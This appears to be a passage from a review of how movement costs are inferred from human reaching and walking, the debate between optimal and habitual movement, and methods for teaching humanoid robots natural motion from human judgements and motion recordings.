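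They tested it on simulated single-joint reaches, where the cost had separate parameters for effort and for the hand's final speed and acceleration. From 100 reaches, the method recovered the parameters with an average error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. A version that ignored signal-dependent noise, which grows with the motor command, had an error of 1.766. Giving that version the average noise level, which a researcher would not normally know, reduced its error only to 0.702. Signal-dependent noise changes which movement is best, so an analysis that leaves it out attributes its effects to the cost.

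There is less evidence from real movement. Schultheis and colleagues applied the method to recorded reaches by a rhesus monkey, and simulations with the inferred cost looked much like the recordings. That is encouraging, but nobody knows the monkey's true cost, so the comparison cannot show that the inferred parameters are right. The method also requires the body's mechanics to be linear and the cost to consist of squared terms, which rules out a realistic arm with several joints.

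In these tests the researchers treated the amount of noise as known. Karg, Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control*, infer the noise level together with the cost. They use a two-level search for parameters that reproduce both the average movement and the variation around it. In a simulated example, this search was nearly 33 times faster than their earlier method, which had taken almost a day.

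### Reaching for a bar

The best-known attempt to recover the cost function of human reaching is the 2011 experiment by Berret and colleagues, which used the two-level search. Twenty people sat facing a vertical bar 2.5 m high, 85 per cent of their arm's length away. They looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip in a single movement. Nobody told them where to touch it, so each candidate cost function predicted an end point as well as a path.

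Each person started from five different arm postures and made 20 reaches from each, for a total of 2,000. Small sticks kept the wrist straight, and the arm moved almost entirely in a vertical plane, so the researchers could model it as two rigid links. They allowed eight candidates:

| Candidate | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Hand jerk | Abrupt changes in the hand's acceleration |
| Joint jerk | Abrupt changes in the joints' acceleration |
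| Joint acceleration | Fast changes in the joints' speed |
| Torque change | Fast changes in the turning forces at the joints |
| Torque | Large turning forces at the joints |
| Geodesic | Long paths through the space of joint angles, with distance based on kinetic energy |
| Energy | Mechanical work by the joints, including work done in braking |
| Effort | Large commands to the muscles |

Although they could touch the bar anywhere, most people kept returning to a preferred region, which depended on their starting posture. They reached downwards from two of the postures and upwards from the other three. Their fingers usually followed a curved path, which arched above the straight line from four of the postures and dipped below it from the fifth.

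The study then searched for one set of weights per person that would reproduce that person's average reach from all five postures. On average, energy made up about 40 per cent of the inferred cost and joint smoothness (joint acceleration and joint jerk combined) about 35 per cent. Hand jerk, torque and the geodesic cost appeared in only some people, and torque change and effort contributed almost nothing. A mix of energy and joint acceleration clearly fitted 15 of the 20 people.

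These percentages are contributions, not weights. A candidate's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value for the chosen movement, as a share of the total cost. In the cup example, weights of 0.8 on jerk and 0.2 on energy led to the smooth reach, where jerk added 3.2 to the cost and energy added 2.0. Jerk had 80 per cent of the weight but contributed 62 per cent of the cost. The gap can be much wider when the candidates have different units. If a researcher switches from joules to kilojoules, the weight on energy has to become a thousand times larger to keep energy's contribution the same. For the most typical participant in the experiment, the geodesic cost had a noticeable weight but contributed less than 1 per cent.

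A term can contribute a lot to the total cost without affecting the movement. If every possible reach took an extra 5 joules, energy would contribute more to the total, but the same reach would still have the lowest cost. The shape of the paths is better evidence for the role of energy. For two of the starting postures, the search could not reproduce the upward arch unless the cost included energy.

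To check the result, Berret and colleagues simulated each reach with each candidate alone and with a fixed mix that gave energy ten times the weight of joint acceleration. The mix came closest to the recorded paths overall. From the same two postures, joint smoothness alone predicted paths that dipped below the straight line, and energy alone predicted paths that arched too high. The mix predicted paths between these, close to the recorded ones.

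Joint smoothness alone predicted one measure, the end point on the bar, better than the mix did. Its average error was about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the mix and 11 cm for energy alone. The comparison also favours the mix somewhat, because the researchers chose its components and their ratio using the same reaches they then used to test it. They limited this advantage by using the same ratio for everybody. A 2026 reanalysis of the recordings re-examined whether one set of weights holds across conditions.

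Two participants did not fit the pattern. One touched the bar all over, and the other became much more variable halfway through the experiment. For both, the search gave energy no weight. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people who are not saving energy, and say that it fitted these two less well than the others. The two had fitting errors of 6.1 and 6.2 cm, well above the group average of 3.6 cm, but another participant, whom the researchers do not describe as atypical, had an error of 6.5 cm.

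For every participant, the mix of costs predicted a shorter slowing phase than the real one. People spent only 42 per cent of the movement speeding up and the rest slowing down. Minimum jerk has the same fault, since its speed peaks exactly halfway. People may slow down early to hit the bar accurately with their eyes closed. None of the eight candidate costs could represent this, because the researchers left out models with noise, including minimum variance, to keep all the costs within one mathematical framework.

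A later experiment also favoured a mix but gave energy a smaller role. Oguz, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control*, recorded 15 people reaching from nine postures to nine small target areas. They allowed four candidates and inferred weights for the individual reaching tasks:

| Cost | Average weight in the mix | Error when used alone (cm) |
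|---|---|---|
| Joint jerk | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| Hand jerk | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| Energy | 0.15 | 7.1 |
| Torque change | 0.09 | 7.3 |

The mix had an average error of 1.2 cm. It was bound to do well against the single costs because only the mix had weights that could be adapted to the movements. Much of the improvement over hand jerk came from measuring smoothness at the joints, and adding the other three costs to joint jerk reduced the error by only 0.7 cm.

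The two experiments do not directly contradict each other on energy, because Oguz and colleagues report weights, Berret and colleagues emphasise contributions, and their lists of candidate costs differ. The targets also differ. Someone who must touch a 5 cm square has little freedom to save energy by choosing where to finish, whereas someone reaching for a tall bar has a lot.

### From human walking to a humanoid robot

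Berret and colleagues used a method from robotics. Katja Mombaur, Anh Truong and Jean-Paul Laumond had developed it in a 2010 study of the paths people take when they walk to a given place and must end up facing a given direction. They wanted a humanoid robot to choose similar paths.

Maroger, Stasse and Watier (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion*, set out the model. It ignores the legs and treats the walker as a point on the floor that faces in some direction and can speed up forwards, speed up sideways or turn. Many earlier models had assumed that people always walk in the direction they face, but people often step sideways when the goal is close. The cost is

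C = ∫₀ᵀ (α₀ + α₁u₁² + α₂u₂² + α₃u₃² + α₄ψ²) dt

The term α₀ penalises time. The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the forward, sideways and turning accelerations, and ψ is the angle between the direction the walker faces and the direction of the goal. Because ψ depends on the goal, the model predicts different paths from a door to a table and from the table back to the door, which matches how people walk.

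Mombaur and her colleagues found the weights with a two-level search on motion-capture recordings, then used the resulting cost to plan a robot's paths. Given a new goal, a computer finds the lowest-cost path to it, and the humanoid robot HRP-2 walks along that path. The robot can therefore walk paths that nobody recorded, which replaying human motion would not allow. *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions*, a later paper by Clever and Mombaur, extended the approach from the path on the floor to the movement of the feet and upper body.

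*Optimization as Motion Selection Principle in Robot Action*, a later paper by Laumond and two other colleagues, acknowledges two limits of the method. The researcher has to choose the candidate costs in advance, and each path the computer finds may be the best only among similar paths.

Maroger and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about the weights themselves. They recorded ten people walking to a table from ten places, with four starting directions at each, and fitted the same five terms. They also added a cost for failing to stop at the goal, because their software could not enforce stopping there as a strict rule. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the table of weights gives time a weight of 1 in both studies.

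| Term | Weight in 2010 | Weight in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 1 |
| Forward acceleration | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.7 | almost 0 |
| Facing away from the goal | 5.2 | 1.3 |

The studies used different people, different software and slightly different costs, so the table does not show which difference changed the weights. Maroger and colleagues consider their model accurate enough for a robot to anticipate where a person is walking. An engineer might be satisfied with either set of weights if the paths look right, but the two sets lead to different conclusions about whether walkers avoid turning abruptly.

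## The view that movement is habitual or merely good enough

Inverse optimal control assumes that people move almost optimally, and it returns weights even if they don't. Some movement scientists think people often find a way of moving that works, remember it, and keep using it without looking for one with a lower cost. Mulla and Keir call a solution good enough if its cost is close to the lowest possible, and habitual if it rests on past experience of what works.

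Ordinary movements are poor evidence on this question, because years of practice can make a habit look efficient. In *Energy Optimization in Reaching Movements*, Kistemaker and Gribble simulated the reach that uses the least energy and found that it closely resembled a real one. They point out that this does not show people minimise energy, since any controller that produces the same path would fit equally well. The more informative experiments change the body or its surroundings so that a different movement uses the least energy, then check whether people switch to it.

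### Muscles that no longer help

The best-known experiments of this kind are by de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012), in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*. Participants pushed with a fixed wrist to move a cursor to one of 16 targets arranged in a circle. Electrodes recorded the activity of the five main wrist muscles, and a computer used it to calculate the size and direction of each muscle's force. In most of the experiments the cursor followed this computed force, so the researchers could change a muscle's effect on the cursor without touching the arm.

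| Change | People | What an optimal controller should do | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One muscle stops affecting the cursor | 6 | Stop using it | Used it 2.87 times as much |
| One muscle becomes very noisy | 6 | Use it less and its neighbours more | Used it as much as before |
| Real damage weakens one muscle | 7 | Use it 1.17 times as much | Used it 1.80 times as much |
| The cursor responds as if the forearm were turned palm up | 5 | Use the palm-up muscle pattern | Stayed closer to the palm-down pattern |

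People could still hit the targets after the first change, but they pushed harder and in a different direction, using their muscles in the usual proportions. The useless muscle therefore worked harder, and its activity had not fallen after 768 trials, or about an hour and a half.

The last two experiments address possible objections. Conflicting information from the cursor and the wrist might have prevented people from adapting to the simulated changes. The researchers therefore weakened a real muscle by stimulating it electrically while forcibly stretching it, which reduced its force by an estimated 15 to 72 per cent but should not have affected its sense organs. Scaling up the old pattern accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in muscle activity, compared with 6 per cent for a model that minimised squared activity. People already use the palm-up pattern whenever their palm is up, which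 addresses the objection that the nervous system cannot produce the optimal combination of muscles.

The groups were small and nobody practised for more than about two hours, so the experiments cannot rule out slower optimisation. De Rugy and colleagues reply that people learned to hit the targets within that time, so it is unclear why they could not also have learned to do it with less effort. They add that when injury or surgery permanently changes the muscles used for walking, the nervous system compensates slowly and incompletely at best.

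Gerald Loeb, one of the three researchers, has developed these ideas into a general theory of good-enough control. In this theory, the brain builds a repertoire of useful movements by trial and error, then recalls and blends them as needed. Different people may end up with different repertoires, which Loeb considers an advantage because it makes a population more robust.

### Reaches that ignore the cheapest path

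Dinant Kistemaker and his colleagues tested whether people choose hand paths to save energy. In *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements* (2010), participants held a robotic handle whose forces made an unusual path require the least energy. After long exposure, they still moved exactly as they had without the forces, and so used substantially more energy than they needed to. Even after practising the path that required the least energy, they did not adopt it when they could choose freely.

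Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2014), in *The cost of moving optimally*, repeated the test with 49 men in seven groups, some of whom faced a force 50% stronger. The handle resisted 30 cm reaches towards and away from the body, but resisted less if the hand curved to the right. According to a detailed model of the arm, minimising muscle activity, muscle force or torque change would bend the path to the right, and more so in the stronger field. Two groups saw an accurate display of their hand as they reached in the force field. After at least 300 reaches, their greatest sideways deviation had changed by 0.2 mm in the weaker field and 1.5 mm in the stronger one, and neither change was statistically significant.

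Other groups saw a display that secretly bent the visible path of the hand by 20 or 30 mm. Those without the force field shifted their real path by 4.0 or 6.8 mm in the opposite direction, even though they had no need to, because the display was accurate at the start and the target. Kistemaker and colleagues could reproduce the paths in every condition with a cost that combined the jerk people saw with the jerk they felt. The experiment is therefore evidence against effort as the cost that shapes the path, but not against optimisation. A habit of moving the hand in a nearly straight line would explain the force-field results equally well.

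Vision probably does not fully explain why reaches are straight. In *Visual feedback of hand and target location does not explain the tendency*, Zahed and Berniker (2018) hid the hand during reaches in a different force field, and in one experiment also hid the target. The paths changed only slightly.

### Settling in a local solution

A search that makes only small improvements can get stuck at a local minimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Motor Memory and Local Minimization of Error and Effort, Not Global Optimization* (Ganesh, Haruno and colleagues, 2010) describes a task with two such solutions. A machine shook participants' wrists, and they had to keep the shaking below a set limit. Unknown to them, the machine adjusted the shaking according to how strongly they tensed opposing wrist muscles. Both low and high tension kept the shaking below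 the limit, but intermediate tension did not.

Five people alternated between sets of free trials and sets in which they had to begin at a given tension for the first five seconds. In the free trials, all five kept using whichever solution they had just been made to use. They returned to high tension even after succeeding with the low-tension solution, which took about 40 percentage points less of their maximum tension. In a second version, with ten people, the gap between the solutions narrowed during each trial. Participants tended to drift back to their earlier solution even in trials that started them at a different tension, and seven of the ten jumped to the more tiring solution.

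Within either solution, the participants gradually relaxed to reduce effort, even where this let the wrist shake slightly more. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that people reduce effort locally but that memory determines which solution they start from. They compare this to the high jump, where athletes refined the straddle technique for years before Dick Fosbury introduced the more efficient flop in the 1960s.

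### Opposing muscles

Muscles on opposite sides of a joint partly cancel each other out. If the biceps produces a torque of 10 units and the triceps none, the net torque flexing the elbow is 10. It is also 10 if the biceps produces 13 and the triceps 3, but the sum of the squared torques rises from 100 to 178. A single-joint model that minimises this sum will therefore never use both muscles at once, though people often do.

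Borzelli, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Effort minimization and synergistic muscle recruitment for three-dimensional force generation*, tested such a model on the whole arm. They recorded 17 shoulder and elbow muscles while people pushed in 32 directions at a fifth of their maximum force, and analysed data from eight people. Minimising squared muscle activity predicted the recorded patterns poorly. Restricting the model to using muscles in fixed groups improved the predictions, but they still had large errors.

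This counts against effort as the only cost, but tensing opposing muscles also makes a joint stiffer and harder to disturb. In *Impedance control balances stability with metabolically costly muscle activation*, Franklin, So and colleagues (2004) found that people stiffen their arms selectively when the surroundings are unstable, and interpreted this as a trade-off between stability and energy. A composite cost could include both. Stability explains the result of Borzelli and colleagues less convincingly, because a splint held the forearm and hand rigidly in place. The participants may have stiffened the arm out of habit.

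### Expectations instead of costs

In 2011 the neuroscientist Karl Friston argued that a theory of movement does not need cost functions. In his account, called active inference, the brain predicts what the moving arm will feel like, and reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match the prediction. A person who expects to feel their hand move smoothly to a cup will move it that way. Prior expectations about movement replace the cost function used in optimal control.

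The two descriptions are closely related mathematically. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives a movement the probability P(x) = e^−C(x)/Z, which can be rearranged as

C(x) = −log P(x) − log Z

Since log Z is the same for every movement, any set of expectations that gives every movement a nonzero probability can be rewritten as a cost, and vice versa. In the cup example, someone who expected to make each of the three reaches as often as the model predicts, and acted on those expectations, would produce the same data as someone who weighed jerk against energy.

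The descriptions lead to different predictions when conditions change. If energy is part of the cost, people should make the middling reach less often when it becomes more tiring. An expectation built up over years of middling reaches may not change until the person has new experience. But Friston's argument does not require expectations to come from habit, since people could also learn to expect efficient movements. It offers an alternative to the cost function but does not show that people fail to save effort.

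### Evidence that people do find cheaper movements

The strongest counterexample comes from walking. In a 2015 study, Jessica Selinger and colleagues fitted people with motorised knee braces whose resistance varied with step rate, so that the rate requiring the least energy was higher or lower than each person's usual one. People shifted towards the new optimum within minutes, even though they had taken millions of steps at their old rate and the change saved less than 5 per cent of their energy. Later work by the same group found that some people began adapting on their own, while others first had to try step rates that used less energy.

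The walking result may differ from Ganesh and colleagues' because a walker can save a little energy by changing step rate slightly, and so can reach the optimum gradually, whereas someone tensing the wrist had to pass through a range where the task failed. This does not explain the reaches in the force field, where even a slight curve to the right should have reduced the resistance. Reaches are brief, so the saving may have been too small to matter, or people's preference for straight paths may have outweighed it.

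Arm movements sometimes adapt to new demands too. Izawa and three co-authors (2008) found that people practising in a new environment appear to learn how it behaves and then look for a better movement, rather than simply cancelling the disturbance and returning to their old path. Faity, Mottet and colleagues (2021), in *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination*, asked 26 seated people to reach for a ball with and without a heavy dumbbell. The trunk contributed 11 per cent of the reach without the weight and 27.5 per cent with it. Leaning and turning reduced the load on the shoulder from 74 to 60 per cent of its maximum. This looks like an immediate response to the extra effort required, but people have lifted heavy things all their lives and may have been recalling a habit that suits them. Faity and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown the strategy to be optimal.

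A habit may also have been optimal when it formed. Using all the wrist muscles in their usual proportions, for example, may have been efficient before the researchers damaged one of them. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Brette similarly argues that evolution at best reaches a state it cannot improve further. Such a state is optimal only locally, and only for the conditions that produced it.

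Researchers may also have measured the wrong quantity. *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements* reports that jerky movements use more metabolic energy than smooth ones, possibly because muscles use extra energy when their force changes quickly. Some movements that seem to favour smoothness over energy efficiency may therefore be energy-efficient. But energy may still not explain the straight reaches, because minimising torque change, which also penalises rapid changes in force, predicted a bend that people did not make.

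### Can any behaviour refute optimality?

Critics can object to these replies that a defender of optimality can always find another cost. In its most general form, the theory is irrefutable, because every movement is optimal for some cost. For any recorded movement r, the cost C(x) = (x − r)² is lowest when x = r. De Rugy and colleagues make a practical version of this point, that researchers cannot use the same data both to infer a cost and to test whether people are optimal.

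Researchers can test the claim if they choose the cost function, or at least a list of candidates, before they change the conditions. If people have had time to learn and still don't shift towards the new optimum, that cost function is wrong. Experiments by Kistemaker and colleagues provide this kind of evidence against energy and several other measures of effort, while Selinger's result supports energy as a cost of walking.

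Ganesh and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain with a different cost, because the same people made different choices under the same conditions. A fixed cost that depends only on the present movement and has a single minimum cannot produce both choices. A defender of optimality could add a penalty for switching. Suppose the cost per trial is 3 for low tension and 7 for high tension, and each switch adds 5. For a person who is already tense, the cost of one more trial is 7 if they stay tense and 8 if they switch, so staying is optimal. Over three trials, however, the total is 21 for staying and 14 for switching. The explanation therefore works only if people don't look ahead or if the penalty is larger. In either case, the cost now depends on the person's history, which is largely the habit view.

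Variation between people is weaker evidence against optimality. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Holmes, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) shows that near an optimum, some combinations of a system's parameters can vary widely with little effect on performance. People can therefore differ a great deal and all be close to optimal. This does not explain the wrist task result, because the two solutions there differed greatly in effort.

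The good-enough view needs its own tests, since it could explain any adaptation as learning and any failure to adapt as habit. In its simplest form, it predicts that people stop improving once they succeed. However, Ganesh and colleagues' participants kept relaxing after they had met the target. People learning a new reaching task also keep reducing their energy use after their muscle activity has levelled off. The evidence better fits a mixture, in which people start from movements they already know and gradually reduce some costs.

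### What a cost fitted to habits describes

If habits shape movement, a cost inferred from recordings partly reflects what people have done before, not only what they want now. A cost fitted to a tense participant in Ganesh and colleagues' study would probably give effort much less weight than one fitted to a relaxed participant, although the two might differ only in the solution each had last been made to use. A robot trained on the tense person's inferred reward would learn to be unnecessarily stiff.

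The error is easier to correct when the habit was once optimal. Someone whose wrist muscle has just weakened still uses the muscle as if it were strong. A researcher who models the weakened muscle and assumes the movement is optimal will conclude that the person prefers to use that muscle. Modelling the wrist as it was before the muscle weakened could give a more accurate cost function, but the researcher would need to know the conditions in which the person learned the habit, and a motion-capture recording does not contain them.

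## The view that robots should learn naturalness from human judgements or human motion

An engineer who wants a robot to walk like a person may not need to know why people walk as they do. People can recognise natural motion even if they can't explain what makes it natural, and motion-capture studios have recorded many hours of it. A program can learn directly from these judgements or recordings, so the engineer doesn't have to decide whether people minimise jerk, energy or anything else.

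Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions*, draw on psychology to defend learning from human judgements. They note that the brain has specialised mechanisms for perceiving the movements of living things, and that people notice even slightly unnatural motion without any training. Hand-written rules tend to miss some kinds of unnatural motion. For example, a rule that checks whether the feet touch the ground properly will accept an arm twisted further than a real arm can go.

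The case for motion recordings is similar. In *AMP* (2021), Xue Bin Peng and colleagues observe that engineers commonly add reward terms for symmetry, stability and low effort, but still find it very hard to get natural behaviour. Recordings define a style by example, even when nobody has a theory of that style, as with a zombie's shuffle.

### Learning a score from people's choices

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network called MotionCritic to score short clips of human motion. Their data set, MotionPercept, consists of people's choices between clips from a motion generator, a program that animates a human figure from a label such as "walk" or "drink". For each choice, the generator produced four versions of the same action from different random starting points.

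Ten adults without special training watched the four clips side by side, each 2.5 seconds long, and were asked to pick the most natural one. They could also answer that all were good or all were bad, but did so for only 2.3 per cent of the 18,260 questions. Each pick yields three pairs, because the chosen clip is taken to be better than each of the other three. The researchers trained and tested MotionCritic on 52,563 pairs.

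The researchers gave the judges guidelines, with video examples, for rejecting clips with jitter, impossible poses, drifting feet or limbs that passed through the body. An inspector checked a tenth of each batch, and the judges had to redo any batch in which their answers differed too often from the inspector's. MotionCritic therefore learned a mixture of what people find natural and what the researchers had told the judges to look for.

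MotionCritic scores a clip from the joint angles and body position in each frame. Training minimizes the loss −log P for each pair of clips, where P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the better clip scores 2 points higher than the worse one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore changes the scores most for pairs that the network ranks wrongly.

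MotionCritic matched the judges' choices on 85 per cent of the pairs not used to train it. Always choosing the clip with less jerk would have matched 65 per cent, and guessing 50 per cent. MotionCritic's accuracy was 81 per cent on clips from a different generator that another person had judged, and 80 per cent when the test answers came from judges who had not contributed to the training data. The judges agreed with one another only about 90 per cent of the time, which left limited room for improvement.

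### Tuning a motion generator

Wang and colleagues then used MotionCritic to improve a generator that starts from random noise and removes it over 1,000 small steps until a movement remains. During tuning, they stopped this process partway, used the generator to predict the finished movement, and scored the prediction with MotionCritic. They then adjusted the generator to raise the score. A penalty discouraged large changes between rounds, and ordinary training on recorded motion continued at the same time.

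After 600 rounds of tuning, the average score had risen from −1.64 to 2.78. Five new volunteers, who compared clips from different stages, tended to prefer the later ones. This improvement took little training compared with the original 350,000 rounds. Too much tuning, however, can make the clips match the requested action less well. A measure of this match fell from 0.98 to 0.88 between rounds 600 and 800. The researchers also had to cap the reward, because without a cap the generator received inflated scores on a few movements while its overall quality declined.

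Direct preference optimisation needs no separate critic. It adjusts the generator so that preferred clips become more probable than rejected ones, relative to a frozen copy of the generator. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) explored this method in *Exploring Text-to-Motion Generation with Human Preference*, using 3,528 pairs judged by laypeople. They found that a reward model trained on so little data tended to overfit, learning the peculiarities of its examples instead of a general rule.

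More recent work has used larger collections. *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025), which describes a motion generator, gathered 40,000 pairs but trained on only the 9,228 in which judges had identified a clear winner. Discarding the rest removes noise, but it probably also removes many of the subtle differences. The judges considered both how plausible each clip looked and how well it followed a written instruction, so their choices don't measure naturalness alone.

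### Judging simulated robots

A robot has to keep its balance, whereas an animated figure can float or slide across the floor without consequence. *HumanTracker* applies preference learning to simulated humanoids that copy human motion. The researchers recorded about 153 hours of movement by 24 professional performers, including dance teachers and fitness coaches. They then used four control programs, called trackers, to try to reproduce the movements in a physics simulator.

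Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics watched pairs of attempts, usually in five-second clips. They first checked whether either robot had lost its balance or failed to complete the motion. If neither had, they compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of walking and overall naturalness, in that order. Each of the 6,000 pairs had one judge, and the team doubled the data by swapping left and right.

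The resulting measure, HumanScore, also uses the Bradley-Terry model. When a judge rated two attempts as similar, training pushes their scores closer together. For each frame, the network receives 539 numbers describing the robot and the pose it should be copying. HumanScore therefore measures how well a robot reproduced a particular movement, whereas MotionCritic scores a clip without being given the intended movement.

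HumanScore agreed with the judges on 90.8 per cent of test pairs, compared with 80.5 per cent for average joint error and 72.3 per cent for jerk. On movements that involve objects or the surroundings, the tracker TWIST2 had a smaller average joint error than the tracker SONIC (0.111 against 0.128 radians) but a lower HumanScore (28.3 against 54.6 out of 100). Joint error may fall short because averaging errors over a whole movement can hide a foot that slides or lands at the wrong moment, which a viewer notices at once. HumanScore also agreed better with the judges when given five seconds of motion instead of one.

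These results come from one simulated robot, and the judges were specialists who followed a fixed order of criteria. High agreement with them does not guarantee the same agreement with people who have never worked on a robot. HumanScore also needs contact forces and other simulator data that a real robot may not be able to measure. Its developers use it only for evaluation, partly because a robot trained on it could learn to exploit its mistakes.

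Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, replace the human judges with a language model, which compares runs of a simulated four-legged robot separately for speed control, stability and smoothness. A network learns a score for each criterion, and the reward comes from the weighted sum of these scores. On flat ground the weights are 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness. Robots trained this way performed as well as or better than robots trained with an expert's hand-written reward. But the researchers instruct the language model to prefer smaller changes in the robot's commands, so they still supply assumptions about good movement, in words instead of formulas.

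*PhysMoDPO* (2026) goes further and uses computed rewards to choose the preferred motions. One motion counts as better than another only if it scores higher on every reward. These labels cost less than human ones, but they are not evidence of what people find natural.

Even human judgements usually come from people who will never use the robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers typically train a humanoid's policy in advance and then freeze it. The people who later live or work with the robot therefore have little influence on what counts as natural in its training.

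### A classifier trained on recordings

A motion prior learns from recordings of people and rewards a robot for moving in a similar way. The adversarial motion prior in *AMP* does this with a classifier, called a discriminator, which tries to tell recorded motion from the motion of a simulated character. Training repeats four steps:

1. The character attempts a task, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed.
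2. The discriminator examines pairs of successive states, 1/30 of a second apart, from the recordings and from the character. It learns to output 1 for recorded pairs and −1 for the character's pairs.
3. The character receives a style reward, which is higher when the discriminator rates its motion as closer to the recordings.
4. The training algorithm updates the character's policy, and the discriminator trains on the new attempts.

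The states include the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. If D is the discriminator's output, the style reward is

r_style = max[0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²]

It equals 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The total reward gives equal weight to style and task:

r = 0.5 r_task + 0.5 r_style

A short calculation shows what the style reward measures. Suppose that a certain pair of states occurs with frequency p in the recordings and q in the character's motion. A discriminator that learned perfectly from equal amounts of both would output D = (p − q)/(p + q). Substituting this into the formula gives

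r_style = 1 − [q / (p + q)]²

The reward is 0.75 if the character makes this small movement as often as people do, and about 0.44 if the character makes it three times as often. The reward depends on how common a movement is in the recordings and has no term for effort or smoothness. A real discriminator only approximates these values, partly because *AMP* adds a penalty, with a weight of 10, that discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output around recorded motion. Peng and his colleagues found this penalty crucial for stable training.

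The method needs little data. The largest set of recordings in *AMP* lasts 434 seconds and comes from eight people, and the zombie style comes from a single 18-second clip. A character can also combine movements that the recordings show only separately. After training on clips of walking and clips of punching, one learned to walk up to a target and punch it. The recordings can also restrict a character's movements. One trained only on walking did not run when the task required a higher speed.

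### A reference trajectory to follow

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, object that the discriminator in an adversarial prior gives the policy a single number, which does not show whether the knee or the elbow is wrong. They also object that training is often unstable, because the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other.

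Their generative motion prior provides a complete movement for the robot to follow. The researchers recorded about 16 minutes of people walking, turning, changing speed and standing. They adapted these recordings to the robot's body (retargeting) by matching limb directions and foot-ground contacts. They then trained a generator to predict the robot's next pose from its present pose and a speed command, and froze it so the reference motion would not change while the policy was learning.

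The policy earns a guidance reward for staying close to the reference:

r_guidance = e^(−0.7‖q − q_ref‖) + e^(−0.7‖p − p_ref‖)

Here q contains the robot's joint angles, p contains the positions of key points such as the wrists and ankles, and the subscript marks the reference. The double bars denote the overall size of the difference. Each term is at most 1. If the overall difference in joint angles is 0.5 radians, the first term falls to 0.70. The policy also receives up to 3.0 for moving at the commanded speed and up to 2.5 for turning at the commanded rate.

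Zhang and colleagues measured naturalness with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall distribution of the robot's motion with that of the recordings. A lower value means a closer match. For joint angles, their method scored 0.93, the best adversarial prior 2.09, and the better of two policies trained without human motion 3.12. That last policy followed speed commands slightly better, so making the motion more human-like may have made the robot somewhat worse at the task. The new policy also got a real humanoid, 1.65 m tall and weighing 60 kg, to walk.

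The comparison favours the generative prior, because the researchers measured naturalness as similarity to the same recordings the reference came from and did not ask viewers which robot looked more natural. The result is good evidence that a reference trajectory helps a robot reproduce recorded motion, but weaker evidence of how natural people would find that motion.

Similar posture also doesn't imply similar forces. The discriminator in *AMP* and the guidance reward of Zhang and colleagues both use positions, angles or speeds, but not the torques that produced the human movement. A robot could therefore satisfy a motion prior while using its joints quite differently from a person. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) compares people with a humanoid trained by reinforcement and imitation learning, at a range of walking speeds, and reports differences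 in both movement and forces.

### Common motion and preferred motion

Preference learning rewards motion that judges choose, while a motion prior rewards motion that resembles the recordings. The difference matters because people don't always prefer recorded human motion. Wang and colleagues showed viewers 120 pairs of clips, each with one recorded and one generated version of the same action. Viewers preferred the generated clip in 62.5 per cent of pairs and the recorded clip in 15.8 per cent. In the remaining pairs, they found the two clips too similar to choose between.

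*ECHO-G* (2026), a study of robot gestures, reports a similar result. In the study, 45 people rated rendered videos of the Unitree G1 humanoid gesturing along with speech. For human-likeness, they gave motion from the paper's gesture generator an average of 3.45 out of 5, and a real person's gestures, retargeted to the robot, an average of 2.67.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings they used had quality problems, and retargeting can spoil a gesture when the robot's proportions differ from the person's, so these results do not show that real human motion looks less human than generated motion. But motion priors for robots are learned from recordings that have gone through this kind of processing. A discriminator cannot distinguish the human features of the recordings from the errors, so it rewards the robot for reproducing both.

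Judgements of short clips have a different weakness, because a clip may not show what makes a movement sensible. When Wang and colleagues applied MotionCritic to a separate set of recordings, many of the lowest scores went to people interacting with objects missing from the clips. For example, someone sitting on an invisible chair seems to defy gravity. A critic trained on such clips might discourage a robot from leaning on a table or bracing itself against a wall.

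*MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses both human judgements and human motion to tune generators of human motion. Its reward model, MotionReward, first learns to match movements to written descriptions. Two small networks are then added, each providing another score. One is trained on people's preferences and the other to distinguish genuine motion from synthetic motion. Combining the scores should make it harder for a generator to improve one quality at the expense of the others. The method also updates the generator at each noise-removing step instead of working back through all the steps, which saves up to 15 gigabytes of memory.

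In their best-known test, tuning reduced a generator's FID by 70.7 per cent, to 0.132, which means its motion resembled recordings much more closely. This is weaker evidence that people would find the motion more natural, because Wang and colleagues had found that FID did not follow viewers' preferences.

### The penalties that remain

Learning from people still requires designing a reward. *HuMBLE* (2026), for example, used human motion to train locomotion for the humanoids Atlas and Unitree G1, but specified one reward function for an initial teacher policy and another for fine-tuning on several tasks. Zhang and colleagues' reward contains 13 hand-written terms besides the guidance and task rewards. Some, such as a penalty of 200 for ending an attempt early, prevent obvious failures. Others closely resemble the candidate costs of movement science.

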